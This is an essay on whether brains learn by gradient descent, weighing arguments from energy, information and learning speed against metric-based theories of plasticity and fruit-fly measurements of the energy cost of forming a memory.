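# Energy and time limits on animal learning, and what they imply about gradient descent in the brain

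## Gradient descent, synapses and the argument from biological limits

Gradient descent is a mathematical method for improving a system that has many adjustable parts. At each step it changes every part slightly, in the combination that reduces the system's error fastest. Engineers train nearly all artificial neural networks this way, including the large language models behind chatbots. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about whether brains also learn this way. Whether the brain runs the standard algorithm for gradient descent, or some equivalent of it, is a "central and yet unresolved" question, according to *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026).

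One objection to the idea that brains use gradient descent is based on the limits under which animals live. Changing the connections between brain cells uses energy, an animal has a limited number of experiences in its lifetime, and a single connection has access to very little of what goes on in the rest of the brain. If gradient descent needs more energy, experience or information than an animal can supply, animals must learn in some other way.

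### A network with one weight

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The smallest possible network has one input, one weight and one output. Suppose the input is 2 and the weight is 1, so the output is 2. The correct output, called the target, is 6. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the target. A common choice is the squared difference between the two, which here is (2 − 6)² = 16.

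Improving the weight requires the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss changes relative to a small change in the weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.01 gives an output of 2.02 and a loss of about 15.84. The loss falls by about 0.16 when the weight rises by 0.01, so the slope is about −16. Calculus gives exactly −16, using the formula 2 × (output − target) × input. The minus sign means that increasing the weight slightly reduces the loss.

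Gradient descent then multiplies the slope by a small number, called the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the first update raises the weight by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The slope at the new weight is −9.6, so the second update raises the weight by 0.05 × 9.6 = 0.48.

| | Weight | Output | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| After one update | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
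| After two updates | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |

Further updates bring the weight closer to 3, where the output is 6 and the loss is zero. Larger steps can overshoot. A step size of 0.3 would move the weight from 1 to 5.8, and the loss would rise from 16 to about 31. Real networks also need small steps because they use the same weights for many examples, and a weight that suits one example may give a worse answer for the next. So each example changes the weights only a little, and training takes many small corrections.

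With many weights, each has its own slope, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. If θ stands for the whole list of weights, L for the loss and α for the step size, one step of gradient descent is

θ(new) = θ(old) − α ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the gradient. In the plainest version, every weight changes after every example. This is dense updating, and much of the energy objection concerns it.

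### What backpropagation adds

The formula does not include a method for computing the gradient. Nudging each weight in turn and measuring the change in loss, as above, would work, but a network with a million weights would then need about a million runs to take a single step. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes all the slopes with one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas the computation needed for nudging grows with the square of that number, as *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) points out.

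*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes the procedure. The network first produces its answer. Each output unit then receives an error term, which is the target minus its output. The error term for a unit one layer back is the sum of the error terms of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the strength of the connection to that unit. This sum is adjusted for how sharply the earlier unit responds to its input. The calculation continues back layer by layer until every unit has an error term. Each weight then changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity multiplied by the receiving unit's error term. In the one-weight network those two numbers are 2 and 4, and their product, 8, is the slope of −16 with its sign reversed and a constant factor of 2 left out.

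Backpropagation solves the credit assignment problem of working out which connections caused an error and how each should change. Whittington and Bogacz give the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in connections in visual, speech or associative areas, or in some combination of these, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

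Brain cells called neurons signal to one another with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spikes affect another neuron. The receiving neuron adds up its inputs and fires its own spike when the total crosses a threshold. This takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short period, according to *Interpreting learning in biological neural networks as zero-order optimization method* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2023). A synapse's strength corresponds to a weight in an artificial network, and synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in that strength.

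Neuroscientists have several rules for when synapses change strength. In one that Schmidt-Hieber describes, a synapse grows stronger if a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. An extended version multiplies the change by the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. A chemical such as dopamine signals this difference. The extended rule needs the timing of the two neurons' spikes, the synapse's current strength, and the reward difference, which is a single number shared by all synapses. Researchers call such a rule local because it uses only signals physically available at the synapse. It contains no gradient and no term for the activity of any other synapse.

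*Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) distinguishes transient from persistent synaptic changes. Transient changes fade within hours or days and do not require the neuron to make new protein. Persistent changes require new protein, and experiments on fruit flies suggest that they use far more of the animal's energy. There is also evidence in mammals that an energy shortage stops transient changes from becoming persistent but does not affect the transient changes themselves.

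### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case against gradient descent in animals runs as follows.

1. Lasting synaptic change is metabolically expensive, and gradient descent makes very many changes.
2. A synapse lacks the information that the gradient requires.
3. Without that information, learning needs more trials than an animal has.
4. Animals in fact learn in few trials.

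Therefore animals do not learn by gradient descent.

The number most often used for the energy premise comes from a small task, recognising handwritten digits. In *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, van Rossum and Pache (2024) estimate that a network needs at least 100 million synaptic updates to do this with 95% accuracy. The total is so large because plain backpropagation changes every synapse on every trial, and even a modest network for this task, with 784 inputs, 100 intermediate units and 10 outputs, has about 79,000 synapses. Many of the changes also cancel out. Li and van Rossum found in a model of a single neuron that learning one pattern partly undoes the changes made for another, and in their model both the change and its reversal use energy.

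Actual brains, however, seem to use little energy on plasticity. *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (2019) estimates that plasticity in the rat brain typically uses 4.0 to 11.2% as much energy as fast excitatory signalling between neurons. The premise could still hold, because the estimate covers only the plasticity that rats have, and a brain that altered every synapse after every experience could use much more. But a claim that plasticity is "expensive" should say what it is being compared with. The premise also applies most strongly to learners that change many synapses at once, and a learner could compute a gradient and then apply only a small part of it. Van Rossum and Pache themselves keep backpropagation and save energy by restricting which synapses may change.

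The information premise is the oldest of the four. Schmidt-Hieber argues that each entry in the gradient generally depends on the other weights in the network, possibly millions of them, and that neurons cannot carry all that information to each synapse. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) likewise finds no known biological counterpart to the system of error signals that backpropagation uses. Whittington and Bogacz agree that a synapse changes only on local signals, but they dispute that the error must be missing from those signals. If connections running backwards through the brain alter a neuron's activity according to its error, the error becomes local information that a simple rule at the synapse can use. The disagreement is therefore about wiring and activity, which experimenters can in principle measure.

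Gradient descent may still be possible if no such error signal reaches the synapse, because a brain could make random changes and keep those that are followed by better results. This method, called perturbation learning, needs only one number shared by all the synapses, such as reward. But each synapse must distinguish its own small effect on the outcome from the effects of all the others. Schmidt-Hieber reports that mathematical guarantees for methods of this family are typically worse than those for gradient descent by a factor of d or √d, where d is the number of adjustable weights. For a million weights, even √d is a thousand. Whittington and Bogacz also report that models with a single global error signal learn slowly and scale poorly to larger networks.

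Schmidt-Hieber observes that a child needs only a few examples to tell dogs from cats, and that people learn to drive in a few hours, while AI systems need thousands of training images for comparable recognition tasks. These are everyday observations, not measurements, and learning in the laboratory can be much slower. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) reports that monkeys that already knew the rules of a matching game still improved only gradually when they had to tell eight new objects apart. Their progress had to be plotted in windows of 500 trials per object. A child who learns "dog" from three examples has also had years of practice at seeing, so those examples may be the last step of a long learning process. If so, we can infer little from them about how the earlier steps worked.

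The four premises are not equally important, and refuting one would not refute them all. Those about information and time form a single argument: a synapse has no exact gradient, using a rough estimate takes too long, and animals learn quickly. Evidence that error signals reach synapses would defeat this argument but not the energy objection, since a synapse with perfect information could still change too often for the animal's energy supply. A low-energy way of storing changes would answer the energy objection, but it would not explain how a synapse gets information about which way to change.

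### Sceptics and defenders

Francis Crick gave the best-known statement of the sceptical view in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). Backpropagation had become popular in 1986, and networks trained with it were producing striking results, but Crick complained that most of them were "unrealistic in important respects" and thought it unlikely that the brain uses backpropagation. One of his objections was that errors would physically have to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron. Stephen Grossberg had already raised a related difficulty, that each neuron would need precise information about the synapses downstream of it.

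Schmidt-Hieber, a recent sceptic, states that local updating makes it biologically implausible that the brain's learning is based on gradient descent. But the paper's main theorem shows that a local, reward-driven rule carries out a modified form of gradient descent on average, with a great deal of noise. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that every connection carries exactly one spike per trial. A reader could cite the paper on either side, depending on whether "based on gradient descent" refers to each update or to the average of many.

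O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues instead that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, does approximate backpropagation. O'Reilly blames Crick's article for a "widespread and persistent belief" that the algorithm cannot fit the biology. O'Reilly reasons that the cortex's learning method must be powerful enough to produce human intelligence, and that no other method tried in machines seriously rivals backpropagation. O'Reilly also proposes that cortical circuits could implement it by representing the error as the difference between a neuron's activity during a prediction and its activity once the outcome arrives.

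The claim about machines holds up well. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of 32 combinations of network and learning method, counts 16 that use the full gradient and 7 that approximate it, and finds no local rule that equals backpropagation in both scale and range of tasks. That last finding is also awkward for O'Reilly's view that the brain runs a local approximation to backpropagation, because nobody has yet built one that performs as well as backpropagation at the scale of the largest networks. The engineering results also come from computer chips, which handle dense arithmetic easily and don't have to obtain their own energy. They give a reason to look for gradients in the cortex, but evolution may have found a method that engineers have not.

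### Three different claims

Part of this dispute comes from confusing three claims. The weakest is that brains improve on some loss function. A stronger claim is that their synaptic changes follow the gradient of that loss, at least on average. The strongest is that brains compute the gradient by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network.

The one-weight network shows how each can hold without the next. The weight again starts at 1, with a loss of 16. One method picks new weights at random and keeps any that lower the loss. It would reject 0.5, which gives a loss of 25, and keep 2.5, which gives a loss of 1. This improves the network without using the slope. Another method raises the weight slightly, to 1.01, measures how far the loss falls, and then changes the weight in proportion to that fall. This is almost exactly gradient descent, but it doesn't pass any error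 backwards through the network.

Evidence of improvement does not show which loss the brain is reducing. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) points out that infinitely many losses can share the same minimum. In its example, the squared error, the absolute error and the fourth power of the error are all lowest at a weight of 3, so a network that settles there could have been reducing any of them. Knowing the loss would not reveal the path taken to its minimum either. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) add that even the "steepest" direction depends on how one measures distance between two settings of the weights.

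Sceptics sometimes treat objections to the strongest claim, that brains use backpropagation, as objections to the middle one, that they follow gradients. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) says that some neuroscientists rejected gradient descent altogether because backpropagation was implausible, although there are other ways to estimate gradients. Schmidt-Hieber comes close to this by supporting a conclusion about gradient descent with a quotation from Crick that concerns only backpropagation. The information premise alone counts against textbook backpropagation, but the argument against gradient-following in general also needs the premises about time, which are meant to rule out slow and noisy estimates. None of the four premises gives reason to doubt that brains improve.

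Defenders can make the opposite mistake of inferring a mechanism from a successful model. Sörensen and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition, in three of their trained macaques and three untrained ones. The median recording site was 63% more selective for particular objects in the trained animals than in the untrained ones. They then trained artificial networks on the same objects. Among networks that performed as well as the monkeys, about 30% reproduced all three of the differences measured in the cortex. Those networks also best predicted changes in features the training had never rewarded, such as how well the cortex registers an object's size. This is good evidence that learning altered the visual system in ways that served the task. But Sörensen and colleagues caution that gradient descent "may not mirror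 biological learning mechanisms". Several learning algorithms working under different constraints matched the recordings, so the match cannot show which one the monkeys' synapses used.

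## When a learning rule counts as gradient descent

The claim that brains follow a gradient can be very strong or almost empty, depending on how one defines the steepest way down. Surace and colleagues compare the problem to reading a mountain map. On an accurate map, the steepest route crosses the contour lines at right angles, but on a map with skewed axes, the same rule gives a different route. A mountaineer can check the map against the ground, but there is no equally obvious way to tell which definition of steepness is right for synapses.

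A synapse's strength depends, for example, on how likely it is to release its chemical signal and on how strongly the receiving neuron responds to each release. These are different physical quantities, so there is no natural way to equate a change in one with a change in the other. Even equal changes in the same quantity may not be equivalent. Surace and colleagues suggest that raising the release probability from 0.9 to 1.0 may use more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. A theory of steepest descent therefore needs both a loss and a metric, which is a rule for measuring the distance between two settings of the weights.

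### One gradient, three steepest directions

Suppose a network has two weights and its gradient is (3, 1). Small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ then alter the loss by about 3Δ₁ + Δ₂. This first-order estimate ignores the loss's curvature, so a longer step downhill always looks better, and finding the best step requires a penalty on distance. The steepest direction gives the largest fall in loss for a given penalty.

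Ordinary gradient descent charges equally for both weights, in proportion to the square of each change. The best step minimises

3Δ₁ + Δ₂ + (Δ₁² + Δ₂²) / 2α

where α is the step size. Calculus gives Δ₁ = −3α and Δ₂ = −α, so the weights move in the ratio 3 to 1.

Suppose the penalty for changing the first weight is ten times as large, so 10Δ₁² replaces Δ₁². The best step becomes Δ₁ = −0.3α and Δ₂ = −α, a ratio of 0.3 to 1. The first weight now changes less than the second, even though it has a larger effect on the loss.

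If the resources an animal uses to learn depend on the total absolute change in the weights, |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|, the ordinary gradient is not the best direction. Each unit of change lowers the loss by 3 if it goes to the first weight and by 1 if it goes to the second, so all of the change should go to the first. With α = 0.01, ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by 0.03 and 0.01 and lowers the loss by about 0.10. Putting the same total change of 0.04 into the first weight alone lowers the loss by about 0.12.

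For any quadratic charge, the general formula is

Δθ = −α M⁻¹ ∇L

where M is a square table of costs. In the tenfold example M has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Entries off the diagonal make it cheaper or dearer to change two weights together than separately. Surace and colleagues count n(n + 1)/2 independent entries for n weights, which is about 500 billion for a million weights, and each entry may vary as the weights change. They conclude that gradient-based models of the brain have doubtful predictive power unless something constrains the metric.

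### Almost any improvement qualifies

With so much freedom to choose a metric, we can find one under which almost any learning rule counts as gradient descent. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that any small change that lowers the loss to first order is steepest descent under some metric.

An odd-looking change shows how this works. With the gradient still (3, 1), suppose a learner moves its weights in the proportions (1, −4). It raises the first weight, although the gradient calls for lowering it. But 3 × 1 − 4 = −1, so the loss falls. The recipe that Shoji and colleagues give for building a suitable metric produces this charge:

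½ (25Δ₁² + 14Δ₁Δ₂ + 2Δ₂²)

The middle term of the penalty is negative when the two weights move in opposite directions, so such changes are penalised less. The penalty is 0.5 for the learner's change of (1, −4) and 134.5 for the ordinary steepest change of (−3, −1). The change that minimises 3Δ₁ + Δ₂ plus the penalty is exactly (1, −4), so the learner took the steepest way down by this measure.

Metrics differ in how unevenly they weight different directions of change. Shoji and colleagues show that if an update makes an angle ψ with ordinary steepest descent, the largest weight must be at least (1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|) times the smallest. For the changes above, the formula gives the following minimum ratios.

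| Changes in the two weights | Angle from ordinary steepest descent | Smallest cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | 0° | 1 |
| −1 and 0 | 18° | 1.9 |
| −0.3 and −1 | 55° | 10 |
| 1 and −4 | 86° | 680 |

The ratio grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°, where the loss stops falling and no metric works.

The result also covers rules that only improve performance on average, including random rules and rules that sometimes make performance worse. Shoji and colleagues see this as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. That reading is generous, because their method requires the learner's actual update and may produce a different metric at every step. It can therefore redescribe any improvement after the fact, but cannot predict the next change.

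*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) takes the unification further by writing change as Mf + b + ξ, where f is a force that usually includes the slope of performance, M is a metric, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Gradient descent fits this formula, and so does natural selection, even though no organism computes a slope. Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It divides change into parts, so no recording from a brain could contradict it.

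A few kinds of learning may still not count as gradient descent. The theorem requires small steps. For large ones, Shoji and colleagues substitute a "discrete gradient", which need not be the gradient of any loss, so a single large synaptic change that stores one event might not qualify. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* gives another possible exception, the Hopfield network, a model of memory that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. It is useful because it stores stable patterns of activity, and its learning rule does not directly minimise a loss.

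### The claim that biological limits can test

The weak version of the claim that brains do gradient descent is that small synaptic changes together tend to lower some loss. The strong version is that brains make dense updates along the ordinary gradient, meaning that every synapse changes in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to its own strength, with the same step size for all synapses.

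The argument from biological limits does not count against the weak form, which requires only that the combined change across synapses goes downhill. No synapse needs to receive its own slope, and some may even change in the wrong direction. The weak form also does not require many synapses to change at once.

So the argument has to be against the strong form. The energy premise is evidence against every synapse changing every time, and the information premise is evidence against each synapse receiving an accurate slope. Neither premise settles how good an approximation has to be to count as gradient descent.

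### Noisy and tilted estimates

An estimate of the gradient can err because of variance, which is scatter from one estimate to the next, or bias, which is the error that remains after averaging many estimates.

A gradient estimate can have variance without bias. If the true gradient is (3, 1) and a learner's estimate is equally likely to be (9, −3) or (−3, 5), the average estimate is exactly (3, 1), so the estimate is unbiased. Leaving out the step size, a step against (9, −3) lowers the loss by 24, and a step against (−3, 5) raises it by 4. The average is a decrease of 10, the same as for the exact gradient.

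But noise slows learning, because real losses curve and long steps overshoot. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the loss added by overshooting grows with the square of the step's length. That square averages 62 for the noisy learner and is 10 for the exact one. The noisy learner's best step size is therefore 6.2 times smaller than the exact learner's, and it makes 6.2 times less progress per step, so it needs more trials.

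A biased learner might instead estimate (1, 2) every time. Its step is 45° off the steepest direction but still changes the loss by −5. Following an estimate of (−1, 2) would raise the loss by 1. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* gives the general condition that the sum of each weight's change times its slope must be negative. The review notes that some proposed plasticity rules are noisy versions of the true gradient, while others have a consistent bias but still meet the condition under reasonable assumptions.

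A biased gradient estimate can even work better than an unbiased one. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) compares two methods that estimate a gradient from random guesses. The first perturbs the activity of units at random and is unbiased. The second uses the next layer's weights to shape the guesses, which introduces bias but greatly reduces variance, and it performs significantly better.

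The harm these errors do depends on the learner. In *Approximate gradient descent and the brain*, Ghosh, Körding and Richards (2022) combined mathematical analysis with simulations in which one artificial network learned to imitate another. Bias did more harm when the gradient was large and less as the network neared a minimum. Variance did more harm in small networks and less when few units were active at a time. They infer that an animal born with well-chosen connections could tolerate more bias, and that a larger brain could tolerate more noise.

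The second inference needs care because, for some methods, noise grows with the network. A larger network helps only if its size reduces the effect of noise faster than it adds noise. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* reports that noise grows with network size in REINFORCE, which learns from random variation and reward, and that its performance drops quickly as neurons are added.

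Some error in the gradient may also be useful. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *How Gradient Estimator Variance and Bias Impact Learning in Neural Networks* that a moderate amount of bias or variance can improve performance on new examples, although both can impair learning on the training examples. The best amount varied with the network's size, the sparsity of its activity, the size of the gradient and the curvature of the loss. An inexact gradient is therefore a weak objection by itself. A sceptic has to show that the error would make learning take more trials than an animal has.

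### Why some theorists keep the gradient

Blake Richards and Konrad Kording, who both also worked on the studies of bias and variance, defend keeping the weak claim, even if it is almost empty, in their 2023 article *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, by Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues including Richards (2023), summarises the reasoning. Even if a brain never estimates a gradient directly, its small synaptic changes must on average have some component along the gradient of whatever it is getting better at.

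This makes the gradient useful for checking theories. Given a proposed plasticity rule and a task, a modeller can calculate whether the rule's changes reduce the loss and at what angle they lie to the direction of steepest descent, even if the rule is purely local and contains no gradient.

Sörensen and colleagues defend a related use of gradient descent, as a tool for working out how a distributed system *should* change to serve a task. They describe it as the optimal solution to that problem, but as the (3, 1) example shows, the best change depends on the costs of changing. Training a model by ordinary gradient descent amounts to assuming equal quadratic costs, whether or not the model's builder intended this.

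*Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) makes the bolder claim that computing gradients "may be extremely easy and common in nature". The paper studies neurons that receive two signals at different times, one carrying the input and the other information about the error. Each synapse changes according to the product of activity at one time and activity at the other, and slowly decays. Once the synapses in the error pathway settle, the second signal becomes the gradient multiplied by a matrix and by a number for each neuron. Those numbers must all have the same sign, or some neurons will increase the loss while others reduce it.

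Because of the matrix, the circuit generally does not follow the ordinary gradient. But the metric comes from the connections in the error pathway. Learning can change those connections too, so the wiring of an untrained animal may not reveal the metric. Once the connections had settled, an experimenter could in principle calculate the metric from them and use it to predict later changes in the synapses that carry the input. This makes the proposal more testable than one whose metric is inferred from the changes it is meant to explain.

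### Observations that could separate the claims

Pogodin and colleagues propose inferring the brain's metric from synapses measured before and after learning. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight without regard to its present size, so many small, roughly independent changes add up to a total that follows a bell curve across synapses. If each change is instead proportional to the weight's present size, the changes in the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve. Experimenters can therefore identify the metric by finding the scale on which the changes form a bell curve. The proof assumes that learning changes the weights only slightly, but given that assumption, the result does not depend on the loss or the data.

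The method was tested on image-recognition networks with 0.3 to 53.4 million weights, retrained under known metrics. It always identified the networks trained with proportional changes, but sometimes confused two metrics that both produce additive changes.

The evidence from brains is less complete. Many studies have found that synaptic strengths are roughly log-normal (their logarithms form a bell curve), with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. Pogodin and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent with ordinary gradient descent. They also analysed the sizes of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, because spine size indicates synaptic strength. Two quite different metrics fitted the data equally well, depending on what the researchers assumed about spine sizes before learning. They say that the data still rule out the ordinary metric, but that conclusion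 also depends on assumptions about initial synaptic strengths, because they had no measurements from before learning.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind could not confirm the strong claim, only count against it. Pogodin and colleagues point out that their framework also allows error signals that are not gradients, so finding the bell curve on the ordinary scale would not show that synapses follow the gradient.

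A sharper test would fix the metric first and then change the task. Suppose earlier experiments had shown that changes to the first weight count ten times as much in the metric as changes to the second, and a new task turns the gradient from (3, 1) into (1, 3). Steepest descent under the known metric predicts changes in the ratio 0.1 to 3. Ordinary gradient descent predicts 1 to 3, and a penalty on total absolute change predicts that only the second weight will move. The weak claim allows all three outcomes, along with many others in which one weight moves the wrong way. The test is hard to run because nobody knows the gradient in an ordinary brain. Experimenters can get around this by choosing how each recorded neuron's activity will affect the animal's reward.

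## The energy an animal spends on forming a memory

The clearest measurements of the energy used to form a memory come from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. A fly can learn to avoid an odour paired with a shock, and the training schedule determines how it stores the memory. Several rounds of training with rests between them (spaced training) produce long-term memory, which requires new protein. The same rounds without rests (massed training) produce anaesthesia-resistant memory, which does not. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (2024) reports that anaesthesia-resistant memory usually lasts no more than four days. Both schedules use the same odours and shocks, so experimenters can compare a persistent memory with a temporary one formed from nearly the same experience.

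### Trained flies die sooner

Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, taught flies to link an odour with a mechanical shock and then exposed them to extreme stress (no food or water, according to a news report by Fagan, 2005). Flies with a new long-term memory died about four hours, or 19%, sooner than the controls, while those with anaesthesia-resistant memory survived as long as the controls.

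Starving flies save energy by forming anaesthesia-resistant memory instead of long-term memory, which takes more energy. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (2013), Plaçais and Preat withheld food from flies for 21 hours and then gave them spaced training. The flies still remembered the odour a day later. A drug that blocks protein synthesis had no effect on this memory, but a drug that disrupts anaesthesia-resistant memory weakened it. Feeding the flies sugar just before training restored long-term memory.

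The switch depends on two pairs of neurons that release dopamine. In fed flies, their activity rises and falls in slow waves after spaced training, which allows long-term memory to form. Starvation suppresses the waves. Plaçais and Preat gave these neurons a heat-sensitive channel and activated them by warming the flies for a minute after each round of training. The starved flies then formed long-term memories, but the flies survived about 30% less time without food and water. Activating the neurons did not shorten survival when the flies had no training, or when they received the odours and shocks separately, so that there was nothing to learn. The warming, the shocks or the dopamine neurons alone therefore probably don't explain the shorter survival.

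Some kinds of long-term memory still form during hunger. A fly can form a lasting memory of an odour paired with sugar after a single round of training, but only if it is hungry. Plaçais and Preat suggest that the meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022), in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory under starvation*, found that starved neurons can take up ketone bodies as an alternative to glucose and use them to form memories of shocks.

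### Fuel use in the mushroom body

To find out where the energy goes, Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, first measured how much flies ate. After five spaced rounds of training, flies drank twice as much sugar solution as controls, but only for the first four hours. Massed training did not increase feeding. The flies had free access to water and moved no more than the controls, so neither thirst nor exercise explains the extra feeding.

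The researchers then looked at the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre, which has about 2,000 neurons on each side of the brain. They used a fluorescent sensor to track pyruvate, which cells make from sugar and mitochondria burn for energy. Neurons in the mushroom body used pyruvate faster after spaced training, but pyruvate use did not change in two other brain structures.

Plaçais and colleagues next altered the fuel supply. Reducing an enzyme that feeds pyruvate into the mitochondria's energy production impaired long-term memory. Reducing a second enzyme, which normally holds the first one back, let flies form long-term memories after two spaced rounds of training instead of the usual five. The researchers conclude that raised energy use in the mushroom body is both necessary and sufficient for long-term memory, though "sufficient" is meant in a limited sense because the flies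 still needed some training. The extra fuel did not improve memory after the full five rounds, so the researchers compare the rise in energy use to a gate that must open before long-term memory can form but does not affect how strong the memory becomes.

Mammals may have a similar gate. Neuroscience News' *Boosting Mitochondria to Enhance Long-Term Memory* reports that researchers blocked a protein that removes calcium from mitochondria in flies and mice. This prolonged production of ATP, the molecule that powers most cell processes, and both species then formed lasting memories after a single training session.

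The temporary kind of memory also uses energy. *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila* (Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that memory after massed training depends on ATP that mitochondria make from fatty acids. The 2017 experiments could have missed this, because fatty acids bypass the enzymes those experiments altered when they enter the mitochondria's energy production. So the survival tests show only that anaesthesia-resistant memory uses too little energy to shorten a fly's life detectably.

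### From sugar and lost hours to joules

In *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023) used these results to estimate in two ways how much energy it takes to form a memory.

The first estimate is based on how much more trained flies ate than controls. They drank about 2.6 micrograms more sugar, which contains 42 millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule) of energy. Girard and colleagues assume that a fly converts 43% of this energy into ATP, which gives 18 mJ, and they round this to 20. The measurements vary widely, with a standard deviation of 160 mJ around the 42, and a second set of feeding data gives 19 mJ with a standard deviation of 85. The average over many flies is more certain than this scatter suggests, but the estimate is still rough.

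The second method uses the lost hours of life. A fly that is not starving uses about 7 microwatts, or 7 millionths of a joule per second. Suppose that a trained fly dies 4.5 hours early because it has already spent 4.5 hours' worth of its reserves on the memory. The cost is then

4.5 × 3,600 seconds × 7 microwatts ≈ 110 mJ

with an error of about 100 mJ either way.

This calculation ignores two complications. Flies use less energy as their reserves shrink, so an hour of life lost near starvation represents less energy than a normal hour. On a restricted diet their energy use drops by about 30%, which would lower the estimate to about 80 mJ. Flies with equal reserves also die at different times, partly by chance, which makes the average loss of life understate the energy spent. When Girard and colleagues simulated 1,000 flies that each used exactly 100 mJ for learning, the method gave 95 mJ.

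A more serious problem is that the flies in the survival experiments had no water. The method works only if a fly dies when its energy runs out, but Mery and Kawecki describe their result as lower resistance to desiccation. If the flies died of thirst, the hours of survival they lost cannot be converted directly into joules.

Girard and colleagues consider the two methods to agree that forming the memory uses on the order of 100 mJ. The first method's figure of 20 mJ includes only the energy in ATP, while the second's 110 mJ includes all the fuel the fly burns. Before the conversion to ATP, the first figure is 42 mJ, which is closer to the second.

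The last step is to divide the energy by the amount of information stored. One bit is enough to record whether to avoid an odour, but Girard and colleagues assume 10 bits to allow for some further detail, which gives about 10 mJ per bit. They estimate that a computer's solid-state drive uses about 0.5 billionths of a joule to store a bit, about 20 million times less.

The 10 bits are a guess, and assuming one bit would raise the energy per bit to 100 mJ. The lesson may also contain more information than it seems to. In *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila*, Jacob and Waddell (2020) trained flies with two odours and paired only one with shocks. After spaced training, the flies had learned both that the odour paired with shocks was dangerous and that the other was safe.

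Energy per bit is also a meaningful measure only if the energy used grows with the amount of information. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives some theoretical support for this, because synapses in its models generally gain information at a rate proportional to the rate at which they use energy. But if raised energy use works as a gate, a fly might use about as much energy to learn a simple lesson as a detailed one.

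How much this energy matters also depends on the animal's size. A fly uses 100 mJ in about four hours, while a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses that much in 5 milliseconds. Even if a person also needed 100 mJ to form a single association, which nobody has shown, it would be a negligible part of the energy they use.

### The cost calculated from molecules

Jan Karbowski's *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* reaches a very different estimate for the rat brain by adding up the energy used by the chemical reactions at a single synapse. It estimates that plasticity uses 4.0 to 11.2% as much energy as signalling, based mainly on these items.

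| Process at one synapse | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Fast excitatory signalling | 8,400,000 |
| Switching proteins on by phosphorylation | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Moving receptors along the membrane | 8,200 |
| Renewing the protein skeleton | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Making new protein | 3,700 |

Phosphorylation, which uses one ATP molecule to attach a phosphate group to a protein, accounts for nearly all of the energy used for plasticity. It is also the least certain part of the estimate. Karbowski had almost no data on how fast most synaptic proteins gain and lose phosphate groups during learning, and so used a middle value for one well-studied enzyme and assumed that 10% of the proteins were highly active. If all the proteins were active at every possible site, phosphorylation would use 15 million ATP molecules a minute, nearly twice as much as signalling.

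Girard and colleagues compared this kind of estimate with their own. They assumed a rate of 3 million ATP molecules a minute, or about 9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synapse over an hour. If 1,000 synapses change, the total is 9 nanojoules (billionths of a joule). The estimate from behaviour, 100 mJ, is about 11 million times larger. That is a gap of seven orders of magnitude, not three as Girard and colleagues state. Karbowski's range for phosphorylation during plasticity is below 3 million ATP molecules a minute, and gives a ratio between about 40 million and 100 million.

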